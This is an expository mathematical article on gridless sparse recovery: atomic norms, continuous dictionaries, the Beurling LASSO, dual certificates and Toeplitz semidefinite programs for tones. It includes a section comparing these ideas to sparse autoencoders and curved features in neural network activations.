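# Gridless sparse recovery: atomic norms, continuous dictionaries and curved features in neural networks

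## Why replace a fixed list of atoms with a continuous family?

Sparse representation is a branch of signal processing and statistics that describes a vector, such as a sound recording or a set of antenna readings, as a weighted sum of a few elementary vectors called atoms. The set of available atoms is the dictionary. In the standard theory, the analyst fixes a finite dictionary in advance. Gridless sparse recovery lets the atoms vary continuously, so a dictionary of tones can include every frequency instead of, say, 64 chosen ones. Engineers use it in radar, wireless communication and microscopy. A related problem has since come up in research on the internals of neural networks, where some of the properties a network represents seem to vary along curves.

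### Sparse codes and coherence

Let x be the observed vector and a₁, …, a_N the atoms, each scaled to length one. A decomposition has the form

x = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_N a_N,

and the list of weights c is the code. The code is sparse if only K of its entries differ from zero, with K much smaller than N. Dictionaries usually hold more atoms than x has entries, so infinitely many codes reproduce x exactly, and sparsity serves as the rule for choosing among them. Unfortunately, finding the code with the fewest nonzero entries is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The common substitute is ℓ1 minimization: among all codes that reproduce x, take the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, |c₁| + … + |c_N|. This problem is convex, so it has no false local minima, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time. When the data are noisy, one minimizes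 the squared error plus a multiple of the same sum, a method that statisticians call the LASSO.

Minimizing total weight favours short codes. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the first two together reproduce x = (1, 1) with a total weight of 2. The diagonal atom alone reproduces it with a weight of √2, or about 1.41, so ℓ1 minimization selects the diagonal atom.

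ℓ1 minimization does not always find the sparsest code, and the classical guarantees depend on how similar the atoms are. The correlation of two unit-length atoms is the absolute value of their inner product, and the coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest correlation between any two of its atoms. If two atoms are nearly parallel, it is hard to tell which of them contributed to x. Yang, Li and colleagues (2016) review the two standard results in *Sparse Methods for Direction-of-Arrival Estimation*. The first is that if x has a code with K nonzero entries and μ < 1/(2K − 1), then that code is the sparsest one and ℓ1 minimization returns it. The second uses the restricted isometry property, which concerns groups of atoms instead of pairs. Its constant δ_K is the smallest number for which the squared length of every combination of K atoms is between 1 − δ_K and 1 + δ_K times the sum of its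 squared weights. ℓ1 minimization is certain to recover a code with K nonzero entries if δ_2K is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. In effect, both results require atoms that are close to perpendicular.

### From a list to a family

In many measurement problems physics supplies a formula for the atoms, with a parameter that can take any value in a range. Elvira, Gribonval and colleagues (2019), in *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?*, define such a dictionary as the set of all vectors a(θ), where θ runs over a parameter space. The map from θ to a(θ) must be continuous, and no two parameter values may give the same atom. The model then reads

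x = c₁a(θ₁) + … + c_K a(θ_K),

with the weights c_k and the parameters θ_k both unknown. This is a continuous dictionary.

The running example here is a tone of unknown frequency. Sampled at n equally spaced moments, a pure oscillation of frequency f gives the vector

a(f) = (1, e^(i2πf), e^(i2π·2f), …, e^(i2π(n−1)f)),

where the complex exponentials keep track of phase and f can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 cycles per sample. A recording of K tones is a sum of K such vectors.

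Several other problems take the same form. A radio wave reaches each antenna in a row with a slightly different delay, and the pattern of delays depends on the angle of arrival. For equally spaced antennas half a wavelength apart, the angle θ produces exactly the tone vector with f = ½ cos θ, so finding directions is the same problem as finding frequencies. *Harnessing Sparsity over the Continuum* (Chi and Ferreira Da Costa, 2019) adds two more examples, finding the firing times of neurons and the positions of fluorescent molecules under a microscope. In both cases the instrument blurs each spike or molecule into a shifted copy of one template, and the unknown is the shift. A Fourier transform turns each shift into a tone, so dividing out the blur leaves a sum of a few tones.

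### A tone between two grid points

The obvious way to apply the standard theory to such a problem is to choose a grid, a finite set of parameter values, and keep only the atoms at those values. For n = 64 samples, the natural choice is the Fourier grid, with frequencies 0, 1/64, 2/64, ..., 63/64. These 64 atoms are mutually perpendicular, so their coherence is zero. A tone at 10/64 has a code with a single nonzero entry.

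If the tone moves to 10.5/64, halfway between two grid points, its correlation with a grid atom d steps away is |sin(πd)| / (n sin(πd/n)). The correlation is 0.64 (about 2/π) for the two nearest atoms, where d is one half, and 0.21, 0.13 and 0.09 for the next three pairs. The two nearest atoms hold 81% of the signal's energy (its squared length), but it takes 32 of the 64 atoms to reach 99%. None of the 64 coefficients is zero, even though the signal is a single tone. ℓ1 minimization cannot find a sparser code, because 64 perpendicular atoms in 64 dimensions allow only one code for each signal.

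Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010) studied this failure, called basis mismatch, in *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing*, and stressed that no physical field is sparse on a Fourier grid. The most direct response is to oversample by placing the grid frequencies 1/(Qn) apart instead of 1/n, for some whole number Q, as Nichols (2014) describes in *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search*. The formula above gives the effect for n = 64.

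| Q | Correlation of the worst-placed tone with its nearest atom | Energy that this one atom misses | Correlation of neighbouring atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 59% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.8% | 0.98 |

The tone at 10.5/64 falls on the grid when Q is 2 or 4, but a tone halfway between two of the new grid points still doesn't exactly match any atom. This mismatch shrinks quickly as the grid gets finer but never disappears, and neighbouring atoms become almost parallel.

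That is enough to make the classical guarantees inapplicable. For two atoms, the coherence condition requires μ below 1/3, and μ already exceeds that at Q = 2. At Q = 4, the restricted isometry condition fails even for a signal with a single atom. The difference between two neighbouring atoms with aligned phases has weights whose squares add up to 2, but its squared length is only about 0.2. Hence δ₂ is at least 0.90, above the limit of 0.41. The full continuous family always contains pairs of distinct atoms with correlation arbitrarily close to 1.

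Recovery can still be possible when both conditions fail, because they are sufficient but not necessary. They protect against the worst signal that the dictionary allows. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa note that n noiseless samples uniquely determine up to n/2 distinct tones, however close together the tones are. In *Compressed Sensing Off the Grid*, Tang, Bhaskar and colleagues (2012) proved that a convex program recovers the tones exactly from a random subset of the samples, with high probability, if the frequencies are far enough apart and their phases are random. Recovery depends much more on the correlation between the atoms in the signal than on the correlation between all the atoms in the dictionary.

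The standard theory also measures the wrong error for this purpose. As Yang and colleagues point out, putting weight on the neighbour of the correct atom counts as a large error in the code, even though it is a small and often acceptable error for someone who wants to know a direction or a frequency. The remaining objections to very fine grids are practical. They require more computation, and nearly identical atoms can make it slow to converge and numerically unstable.

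### Three remedies

One remedy is to drop the grid and optimize over the whole family. The sum of absolute weights then becomes the atomic norm, the smallest total weight with which atoms from the continuous dictionary can build x. The problem stays convex, the grid mismatch disappears, and the theoretical guarantees are strong. But there are now infinitely many atoms to search, and searching them exactly depends on special structure in a(θ). The gridless methods that Yang and colleagues survey apply only to evenly spaced rows of sensors, or to such rows with some sensors missing.

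Another option is to refine the grid adaptively by solving the problem on a coarse grid, adding points near the atoms that received weight, and solving again. This works with ordinary ℓ1 software and any sensor arrangement. The mismatch shrinks with each round but never disappears entirely.

Other methods estimate positions and weights jointly. Some hold the grid fixed and attach a small unknown offset to each grid point, using the slope of the family at that point: a(θ) ≈ a(θ̄) + (θ − θ̄)a′(θ̄), where θ̄ is the nearest grid value. Others let the grid points move during the optimization. Both approaches can place the atoms at or very near the true parameters with a modest number of grid points. However, most of these formulations are no longer convex, so an algorithm may return a solution that is only locally optimal.

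None of the three prevents overlap between atoms from causing errors. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which each atom a(θ) is a Gaussian bump centred at θ. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method that picks the atom with the highest correlation, fits the weights, subtracts the result and repeats. When the signal is the sum of two bumps with positive weights, its first pick is always wrong, even with the full continuous dictionary and no noise, because each bump shifts the peak of the correlation away from the centre of the other.

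### The same question inside a neural network

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for each position in the input (in a language model, each word or piece of a word). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Much current work on interpreting networks assumes that an activation is a sparse sum, in which only a few of a very large number of features are present at once.

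Nobody hands the researcher a dictionary for these vectors, so the dictionary has to come from data. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few learned directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write it in two steps. An encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, which yields N numbers, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies those numbers by a second matrix and adds another offset to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize

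‖x − x̂‖² + λ S,

where S measures how much of the code is in use (often the same ℓ1 sum as before) and λ sets its price. The columns of the decoder matrix are the atoms, and the encoder's output is the code. In contrast to ℓ1 minimization, which solves a new optimization problem for every x, the encoder computes its code in a single pass. The largest SAEs have millions of atoms.

A single direction suits a feature that is either present or absent, or that varies only in strength, but it is less suited to a feature with a changing value, such as the hour of the day. Suppose a network represented the hour as a point on a circle, a(θ) = cos θ · u + sin θ · v, where u and v are two perpendicular directions in activation space and θ is the angle of the hour hand on a 24-hour clock. An SAE with eight evenly spaced directions on that circle would approximate it with a grid. An hour midway between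 two of these directions would have a correlation of 0.92 with the nearest, and neighbouring directions would have a correlation of 0.71 with each other. With 24 directions, these figures rise to 0.99 and 0.97, so the fit is closer but the neighbours are more correlated, which is the trade-off shown in the table above. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports many curved structures in the activations of a pretrained language model. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs trained on points from a plain circle can lower their loss by tiling it, or covering it with many directions that each serve a small arc.

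The parallel has limits. A circle lies in a plane, so two neighbouring directions together reproduce any point between them exactly, and the grid needs one extra active atom. But any n tones with different frequencies are linearly independent, which is why the tone at 10.5/64 spread over the entire Fourier grid. How much a finite dictionary loses on a feature therefore depends on how many dimensions the curve spans.

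A more serious difference is that a(θ) is known in signal processing but not for a network. The layout of the antennas or the optics of the microscope determines it, and every calculation in this section used the formula. For a network, the researcher has only the activations to learn from, and does not know the shape of the curves, how many there are, or even whether a given feature is a curve, a surface or a single direction. A trained SAE returns a long list of directions without marking which belong to the same curve. Grouping directions by similarity, a natural first attempt, may not be enough to find the curved structures, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* The paper instead proposes a method based on which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other.

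## What is the atomic norm, and why does minimizing it select few atoms?

ℓ1 minimization picks the decomposition of x with the smallest total weight. The same rule makes sense when the dictionary is infinite, and the atomic norm is the total weight it arrives at. Let A be the set of all atoms together with their negatives, so that a negative weight on a counts as a positive weight on −a. (For tones, whose weights are complex, A contains every phase-shifted copy e^(iφ)a(f).) Then ‖x‖_A is the smallest value of

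c₁ + … + c_K such that x = c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K,

where each a_k belongs to A, each c_k is at least zero, and K can be any whole number.

There is an equivalent geometric definition, which Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, took as their starting point. The convex hull of A, written conv(A), is the set of all weighted averages of atoms. The atomic norm is the factor by which one has to scale the hull so that it just reaches x:

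‖x‖_A = inf { t ≥ 0 : x ∈ t · conv(A) }.

Mathematicians call this scaling factor the gauge of the hull. The definitions agree. If a decomposition of x has total weight t, dividing the weights by t makes them add up to 1, so x/t is a weighted average of atoms and lies in the hull. Conversely, if x/t lies in the hull, multiplying the weights in its average by t gives a decomposition of x with total weight t.

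In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the atoms and their negatives are the corners of a hexagon. As the hexagon grows from the origin by a factor t, it first reaches x = (1, 1) at t = √2, at the corner for the diagonal atom. In general, x lies on some face of the scaled hull, and the atoms at the corners of that face combine to form x.

Negative weights sometimes make no physical sense. The brightness of a fluorescent molecule, for example, can't be negative. One can then leave the negated atoms out of A. The gauge still works, but it is no longer a true norm, since x and −x may have different values and some vectors may have no decomposition. Most papers still call it the "atomic norm".

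### Familiar norms as special cases

If the atoms are the coordinate vectors and their negatives, their convex hull is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. Only the i-th coordinate vector and its negative can contribute to xᵢ, so the atomic norm is |x₁| + … + |x_n|, the ℓ1 norm.

For matrices, one can take as atoms all products uvᵀ of unit vectors u and v, which are the rank-one matrices of length one. This dictionary is already continuous. Its atomic norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and engineers minimize it to find low-rank matrices.

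Now suppose the dictionary consists of several given subspaces V₁, …, V_G, and every unit vector in any of them is an atom. If a decomposition uses several atoms from the same subspace, their sum is a single vector x_g in that subspace. By the triangle inequality, the length of x_g is at most the total weight of those atoms, so merging them into one atom never costs more. The atomic norm is therefore the smallest value of

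‖x₁‖ + … + ‖x_G‖ such that x = x₁ + … + x_G, with x_g in V_g.

For example, if six coordinates form three blocks with the values (3, 4), (0, 0) and (5, 12), this sum of block norms is 5 + 0 + 13 = 18, while the ℓ1 norm is 24. Each active subspace adds a term that depends on the length of its block but not on the block's direction. If the only subspace is the whole space, the atomic norm is the Euclidean length.

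Different sets of atoms can have the same norm. *The Ordered Weighted ℓ1 Norm* (2014) points out that adding atoms from inside the convex hull leaves the norm unchanged, because mixtures of the existing atoms already reproduce them with the same total weight. Atoms of equal length avoid this problem, since no unit vector is an average of other unit vectors.

### Is there a better convex penalty?

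Chandrasekaran and colleagues also argue that the atomic norm is in a sense the best convex penalty for a given set of atoms. They consider an analyst who sees only some linear measurements y = Φx and looks for the x with the smallest penalty that fits them. Recovery fails if some direction away from the true x leaves the measurements unchanged and does not raise the penalty, so a penalty is better if there are fewer directions in which it does not rise.

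A fair penalty should have the same value at every atom. If it is also convex, it can't exceed that value on the segment from one atom a to another, a′. Every fair convex penalty therefore has a′ − a among the directions in which it doesn't increase from a. For the atomic norm, the only such directions are these differences and their positive combinations.

That argument covers signals made of a single atom. The same paper notes that sums of a few atoms lie on low-dimensional faces of the hull, where the set of harmful directions is smaller than on larger faces. With random Gaussian measurements, 2s log(p/s) + 5s/4 of them are enough, with high probability, to recover a vector of length p with s nonzero entries. That is about 105 measurements for 10 nonzero entries out of 1,000. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, which has 10,000 entries, about 1,200 measurements are enough. *Compressed sensing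 in Hilbert spaces* (2017) gives a more general reason to focus on atomic norms. It shows that for any convex penalty, there is an atomic norm that achieves noiseless recovery with more measurement operators.

### Measures in place of lists

With a continuous dictionary, the definition still has an awkward feature. The parameters θ₁, …, θ_K are unknown, and x depends on them nonlinearly. The standard way around this is to describe the whole decomposition by a measure μ on the parameter space Θ, which assigns a weight to every region of it. A single atom at θ₁ with weight c₁ is a spike of mass c₁ at θ₁. A sum of K atoms is a measure with K spikes, and the model becomes

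x = ∫ a(θ) dμ(θ).

The counterpart of the ℓ1 norm is the total variation |μ|(Θ), the largest sum we can get by cutting Θ into pieces and adding up the absolute values of their weights. For a measure made of spikes, this equals |c₁| + … + |c_K|. (In image processing, the same term refers to a different quantity, the total change in brightness across a picture.) The atomic norm of x is the smallest total variation among all measures that reproduce x.

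Optimizing over measures makes the problem convex. The average of a spike at 10° and a spike at 20° is a measure with a spike of half the weight at each angle, and it produces the average of the two signals. Averaging the positions instead would put a spike at 15°, which generally produces a different signal. De Castro, Gadat and Marteau (2026) stress in *Fast Spawn&Prune (FS&P)* that the problem is convex over measures but becomes non-convex when written in terms of the weights and positions of a fixed number of spikes.

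De Castro and Gamboa (2011), in *Exact Reconstruction using Beurling Minimal Extrapolation*, studied the noiseless problem for general families of measurements. The title refers to the mathematician Arne Beurling, who considered the Fourier case in 1938. For noisy data, Bredies and Pikkarainen (2010), in *Inverse problems in spaces of measures*, analysed the problem

minimize ½‖x − ∫ a(θ) dμ(θ)‖² + λ|μ|(Θ),

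where λ > 0 sets the price of weight. Azaïs, De Castro and Gamboa (2013), in *Spike detection from inaccurate samplings*, call it the Beurling LASSO, or BLASSO. If Θ is a finite grid, it reduces to the ordinary LASSO.

Bredies and Pikkarainen proved that the BLASSO always has a solution. They also explain why this requires measures rather than ordinary density functions. A sequence of ever taller and narrower densities can keep lowering the objective while it approaches a spike, which is not a density, so the best density may not exist. Their theory also allows the weight at each θ to be a vector instead of a number. With finitely many spikes, the penalty is then the sum of those vectors' lengths, as in the block norm, except that there is now a block at every point of a continuum.

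### Why finitely many atoms are enough

A measure can spread its weight over a whole interval, but the best one consists of spikes because of the problem's extreme points. An extreme point of a convex set is a point that is not the midpoint of two other points in the set, like the corner of a polygon. Among measures with total variation at most 1, the extreme points are the single spikes of mass 1 or −1, because any measure with weight in two separate regions is a weighted average of two others, one for each region.

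Suppose x consists of M real numbers, and a minimizer μ that reproduces x has weight in M + 1 separate regions. Each region contributes a vector with M entries to x. Any M + 1 such vectors are linearly dependent, so one can scale the regions' weights slightly up or down without changing x. The total weight changes at a constant rate under this adjustment, and the rate must be zero, because otherwise the adjustment or its reverse would bring the total weight below the minimum. The two adjusted measures are therefore also minimizers, and μ is their midpoint, so μ is not an extreme point of the solution set. Any minimizer that is an extreme point therefore consists of at most M spikes. Such a minimizer always exists, because the solution set is nonempty, compact and convex, and every such set has an extreme point.

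Results of this kind are called representer theorems. Fisher and Jerome proved the one for measures in 1975, as *An Epigraphical Approach to the Representer Theorem* (2019) recounts. A more general theorem by Dubins and Klee on slices of convex sets gives at most M + 1 atoms, and the optimality of the solution reduces this bound to M. *Convex Regularization and Representer Theorems* (Boyer, 2018) extends the idea to gauges of other convex sets. The theorem for measures also covers the BLASSO, because all BLASSO solutions produce the same fitted signal and each has the smallest total variation of any measure that produces it.

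But M is usually large. A recording of 64 complex samples contains 128 real numbers, so the theorem allows up to 128 tones. A minimizer also doesn't have to be a sum of spikes. For the click (1, 0, …, 0), any decomposition has a total weight of at least 1, because every tone's first entry has absolute value 1. The 64 Fourier tones with weight 1/64 each reproduce the click with a total weight of exactly 1. The same grid shifted by any amount and a uniform spread over all frequencies also do this. *Super-resolution by means of Beurling minimal extrapolation* (2016) gives an example of a minimizer that has no spikes but is concentrated on a set of zero length.

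So minimizing total weight doesn't give every signal a sparse decomposition. No sum of fewer than 64 tones produces the click, for example, so it has no sparse decomposition to find. We need a different tool to determine whether minimization finds the sparse decomposition of a signal that has one.

### The dual norm and the certificate

Any vector p of the same size as x can serve as a test of the atoms. The dual norm of p is its largest correlation with any atom:

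‖p‖*_A = sup over θ of |⟨a(θ), p⟩|.

The dual norm is also the largest value of ⟨x, p⟩ among all x with atomic norm at most 1, because a weighted average of correlations can't exceed the largest of them. For the ℓ1 norm, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of p. For the nuclear norm, it is the largest singular value of p. For the sum of block norms, it is the length of the longest projection of p onto one of the subspaces. For tones, ⟨a(f), p⟩ is a trigonometric polynomial in f whose coefficients are the entries of p, and the dual norm is the height of its highest peak.

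If ‖p‖*_A ≤ 1, then ⟨x, p⟩ is a lower bound on the atomic norm of x. A decomposition whose total weight equals this bound must be optimal. With a slightly stronger condition, it is the only optimal one. Suppose that x = c₁a(θ₁) + … + c_K a(θ_K), with no c_k equal to zero, and that some vector p satisfies

1. ⟨a(θ_k), p⟩ = sign(c_k) for each k, and
2. |⟨a(θ), p⟩| < 1 for every other θ.

Suppose also that the K atoms are linearly independent. De Castro and Gamboa proved that this decomposition is then the unique minimizer among all measures. The proof is short. By the first condition,

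|c₁| + … + |c_K| = c₁⟨a(θ₁), p⟩ + … + c_K⟨a(θ_K), p⟩ = ⟨x, p⟩.

Let ν be any other measure that reproduces x. Then

⟨x, p⟩ = ∫ ⟨a(θ), p⟩ dν(θ) ≤ |ν|(Θ),

because the correlations never exceed 1 in absolute value. So ν costs at least as much. If ν has any weight away from θ₁, …, θ_K, the second condition makes the inequality strict and ν costs more. A competitor that ties must therefore use only the same K atoms, and since these are linearly independent, it must give them the same weights.

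The vector p is a dual certificate. It depends on the positions and signs of the atoms but not on the sizes of their weights, so the same certificate works even when one atom is much fainter than another. Azaïs and colleagues note that a decomposition is a minimizer if and only if some p satisfies the first condition and the weaker requirement that no correlation exceeds 1 in absolute value. For the click, p = (1, 0, …, 0) has a correlation of exactly 1 with every tone, so it proves that the Fourier decomposition is optimal but doesn't rule out other minimizers.

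Bredies and Pikkarainen showed that a measure solves the BLASSO if and only if the residual, x minus the fitted signal, has a correlation of at most λ in absolute value with every atom, and its correlation with each atom in use equals λ times the sign of that atom's weight. The residual divided by λ therefore serves as the certificate p. If x is one unit-length atom with weight c > λ, the BLASSO returns the same atom with weight c − λ, so the position is exact but the weight is too small. If no atom has a correlation with x above λ in absolute value, the solution is zero.

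### Two atoms that merge on a circle

The smallest case in which the method fails to separate two atoms needs only two dimensions. Let a(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), so that the atoms form the unit circle. Their hull is the disc, and the atomic norm is the ordinary length of x. Now add the atoms at 0° and 60°:

a(0°) + a(60°) = (1.5, 0.87) = 1.73 · a(30°).

The coefficients sum to 2 when this signal is written as two atoms, but a single atom at 30° needs a coefficient of only √3, or about 1.73, so the method merges the two. No certificate exists for the original pair, because the correlation of the circle's atoms with any p is a single cosine wave in θ, which reaches its maximum at only one angle. If it equals 1 at both 0° and 60°, it must rise to about 1.15 between them, which exceeds the certificate's limit of 1.

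No method, including atomic norm minimization, could tell from the vector (1.5, 0.87) whether it came from the two atoms or the single one, and the single atom is also the sparsest decomposition. The hypothetical circle of hours in the previous section has the same defect, because if two hours were present at once, their sum would look like one hour halfway between them.

We can fix this by making the curve bend through more dimensions. One way is to add harmonics, which are coordinates such as cos 2θ and sin 2θ that go through several cycles as θ goes around once. The sum of two equal atoms 60° apart has a first harmonic of size 2 cos 30° = 1.73 and a second harmonic of size 2 cos 60° = 1. A single atom has the same size in both, so it can no longer match the pair. Adding a constant coordinate also helps, because it gives the sum of the weights. The table shows the result of minimizing total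 weight, with negative weights allowed, when x = a(0°) + a(60°).

| Coordinates of a(θ) | Smallest total weight | Decompositions that attain it |
|---|---|---|
| cos θ, sin θ | 1.73 | 1.73 at 30° |
| cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ | 1.73 | 1.37 at 30° and −0.37 at 210° |
| 1, cos θ, sin θ | 2 | infinitely many, such as the true pair, or 1.87 at 30° and 0.13 at 210° |
| 1, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ | 2 | only the true pair |

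The negative atom at 210° in the second row is a little surprising. It matches a positive atom at 30° in the first harmonic and a negative atom at 30° in the second, so it reduces the second harmonic from 1.73 to 1 without increasing the sum of the absolute weights. The constant coordinate rules this out, because the weights 1.37 and −0.37 add up to 1 instead of 2. Alone, the constant fixes only the sum of the weights, not the positions of the atoms.

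For the last row, one can write down the certificate. Let u = θ − 30° be the angle from the midpoint. The function

P = 1 − ½(cos u − cos 30°)² = 0.375 + 0.866 cos u − 0.25 cos 2u

uses only the available coordinates. It equals 1 at 0° and 60° and lies strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere else. De Castro and Gamboa use the same idea in general: subtract from 1 a small multiple of a nonnegative function that vanishes exactly at the true positions. With suitable measurement functions, such as the powers 1, x, x², …, this recovers any s positive weights from 2s + 1 measurements, however close together the atoms are. Here s = 2 and there are five coordinates. They also show that the constant function matters, by constructing families without it for which a cheaper measure fits the same data.

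At 30°, however, the certificate dips only to 0.991, so an atom at the midpoint is barely worse than one in a correct position, and a little noise could make the midpoint atom the better choice.

Atoms with opposite signs are harder to recover, even without noise. For a(0°) − a(60°), the certificate has to fall from 1 to −1 within 60° while staying between those values everywhere. With m harmonics, cos mθ makes this fall fastest, taking 180°/m, so this pair needs at least three harmonics. For larger numbers of atoms with arbitrary signs, *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution* (Candès and Fernandez-Granda, 2012) proved that a certificate exists when neighbouring atoms are at least two wavelengths of the highest harmonic apart and there are enough harmonics.

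## How can a search over infinitely many atoms be computed exactly?

A certificate p proves that a decomposition is optimal, but someone still has to find it. Every p whose dual norm is at most 1 gives a lower bound on the atomic norm of x, so it makes sense to look for the p with the highest bound:

maximize Re⟨x, p⟩ subject to |⟨a(θ), p⟩| ≤ 1 for every θ.

This is the dual problem (Re means the real part), and for tones its optimal value equals the atomic norm. It has finitely many unknowns, the entries of p, but infinitely many constraints, one for every θ. *Exact solutions to Super Resolution on semi-algebraic domains in higher dimensions* (De Castro, Gamboa and colleagues, 2015) identifies this as the main practical obstacle. If we keep only the constraints at grid points, we get the dual of ordinary ℓ1 minimization on that grid, and the correlation can rise above 1 between grid points.

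### One matrix in place of infinitely many constraints

For tones, the correlation is a trigonometric polynomial,

P(f) = ⟨a(f), p⟩ = p₀ + p₁e^(−i2πf) + … + p_(n−1)e^(−i2π(n−1)f),

and control theory offers a finite test for whether such a polynomial stays within bounds. The test uses Hermitian matrices, which equal their own conjugate transpose (marked by a star). Such a matrix M is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently if q*Mq ≥ 0 for every vector q. The bounded real lemma states that |P(f)| ≤ 1 for every f if and only if some n × n Hermitian matrix H satisfies two conditions:

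1. The block matrix [H, p; p*, 1] is positive semidefinite. (The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.)
2. The entries on the main diagonal of H add up to 1, and those on every other diagonal add up to 0.

Such an H is enough because the first condition is equivalent to H − pp* being positive semidefinite, which implies that a(f)*H a(f) ≥ |P(f)|² for every f. The left side is a sum of the entries of H, with all entries on the same diagonal multiplied by the same power of e^(i2πf). By the second condition, this sum equals 1 for every f, so |P(f)| ≤ 1.

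In the other direction, suppose |P(f)| never exceeds 1. Then 1 − |P(f)|² is a nonnegative trigonometric polynomial. By the Fejér–Riesz theorem, any such polynomial in one variable can be written as a squared magnitude |R(f)|², where R has n coefficients r = (r₀, …, r_(n−1)). The matrix H = pp* + rr* then meets both conditions, so a single algebraic identity can replace checking the bound at infinitely many frequencies.

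This lemma turns the dual problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix must be positive semidefinite. Standard software can solve such programs. Candès and Fernandez-Granda count (n + 1)²/2 variables in this one, or about 2,100 for 64 samples.

### The Toeplitz program

The dual problem searches for a certificate. Its counterpart, the primal problem, searches for the atoms. Bhaskar, Tang and Recht (2012), in *Atomic norm denoising with applications to line spectral estimation*, derive it by taking the dual of the program above. The atomic norm of x is the smallest value of

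tr(T(u))/(2n) + t/2 such that [T(u), x; x*, t] is positive semidefinite.

Here x is the given signal with n samples, t is a real number, and u is a list of n complex numbers. T(u) is the Hermitian Toeplitz matrix with first column u, meaning that the entries along each diagonal are equal. The trace tr is the sum of the main diagonal, so tr(T(u))/n is the value repeated on that diagonal. If we add ½‖x − y‖² to λ times this objective and also minimize over x, we get the BLASSO for a noisy recording y.

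The requirement that T(u) be Toeplitz contains all the information about the dictionary. If T(u) could be any positive semidefinite matrix, the minimum would be ‖x‖/√n, which is the atomic norm when every vector of norm √n is an atom.

Tang and colleagues prove the formula directly, in two steps. The first shows that the program's value is at most the atomic norm. Take any decomposition x = c₁a(f₁) + … + c_K a(f_K) and set

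T = |c₁|a(f₁)a(f₁)* + … + |c_K|a(f_K)a(f_K)* and t = |c₁| + … + |c_K|.

The entry of a(f)a(f)* in row j and column l is e^(i2π(j−l)f), which depends only on j − l, so T is Toeplitz. The block matrix is positive semidefinite because it is a sum of terms |c_k|v_k v_k*, where v_k is a(f_k) times the phase of c_k, with a 1 appended. Each diagonal entry of T equals |c₁| + … + |c_K|, and so does t. The objective therefore equals the total weight of the decomposition, so the program's minimum is no greater than the total weight of any decomposition.

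The second step has to extract a decomposition from an arbitrary feasible pair u and t, and it relies on a much older result. Every positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrix of rank r can be written as

T(u) = d₁a(f₁)a(f₁)* + … + d_r a(f_r)a(f_r)*

with positive numbers d₁, …, d_r and r different frequencies. Yang, Xie and Stoica (2015), in *Vandermonde Decomposition of Multilevel Toeplitz Matrices With Application to Multidimensional Super-Resolution*, trace it to work by Carathéodory and Fejér from 1911, which Pisarenko rediscovered in the 1970s and used to estimate frequencies. The name "Vandermonde decomposition" comes from the matrix with columns a(f₁), …, a(f_r), each of which lists the successive powers of one number.

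Because the block matrix is positive semidefinite, every vector q satisfies

|q*x|² ≤ t · q*T(u)q.

If q is perpendicular to all r atoms, the right side is zero, so q is perpendicular to x as well. Therefore x is a combination w₁a(f₁) + … + w_r a(f_r) of those atoms. Different tones are linearly independent, so we can now choose a q whose inner product a(f_k)*q with each atom is the phase of w_k. The inequality becomes

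(|w₁| + … + |w_r|)² ≤ t(d₁ + … + d_r).

The square root of a product of two numbers is at most their average, so |w₁| + … + |w_r| is at most half of t + d₁ + … + d_r, which is the objective. The decomposition we found therefore has total weight no greater than the objective, so the program's value can't be below the atomic norm.

The program minimizes the trace of T(u), while the number of tones is its rank. Tang and colleagues show that minimizing the rank instead would give the decomposition with the fewest tones. *Enhancing Sparsity and Resolution via Reweighted Atomic Norm Minimization* (Yang and Xie, 2014) says that rank minimization could separate tones however close together they are, but is NP-hard. The trace is a substitute for the rank, just as the ℓ1 norm is a substitute for the number of nonzero weights.

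### A case with three samples

Let x = (2, 0, 2), the sum of a(0) = (1, 1, 1) and a(½) = (1, −1, 1). The Fourier grid for three samples has the frequencies 0, ⅓ and ⅔, so the second tone lies halfway between two grid points.

For the primal program, the construction above gives t = 2 and a Toeplitz matrix T with rows (2, 0, 2), (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). The objective is 6/6 + 2/2 = 2. For the dual, p = (½, 0, ½) is feasible, because the diagonal matrix H with entries ½, 0 and ½ has the right diagonal sums and H − pp* equals rr* with r = (½, 0, −½). This p gives the lower bound ⟨x, p⟩ = 2. The two values agree, so both solutions are optimal and the atomic norm is 2.

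We can find the frequencies in two ways. The first uses the dual polynomial, whose modulus |P(f)| = |cos 2πf| reaches 1 only at f = 0 and f = ½. The second uses T, which has rank 2 and sends the vector (1, 0, −1) to zero, so every atom in its decomposition must be perpendicular to that vector. This requires e^(i4πf) = 1, which also leaves only 0 and ½. Solving c₁ + c₂ = 2 and c₁ − c₂ = 0 then shows that both weights are 1.

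Three samples are generally too few to determine two tones, so other pairs of tones also fit these samples. For example, the frequencies 1/12 and 5/12 reproduce x, but with a total weight of 2.31.

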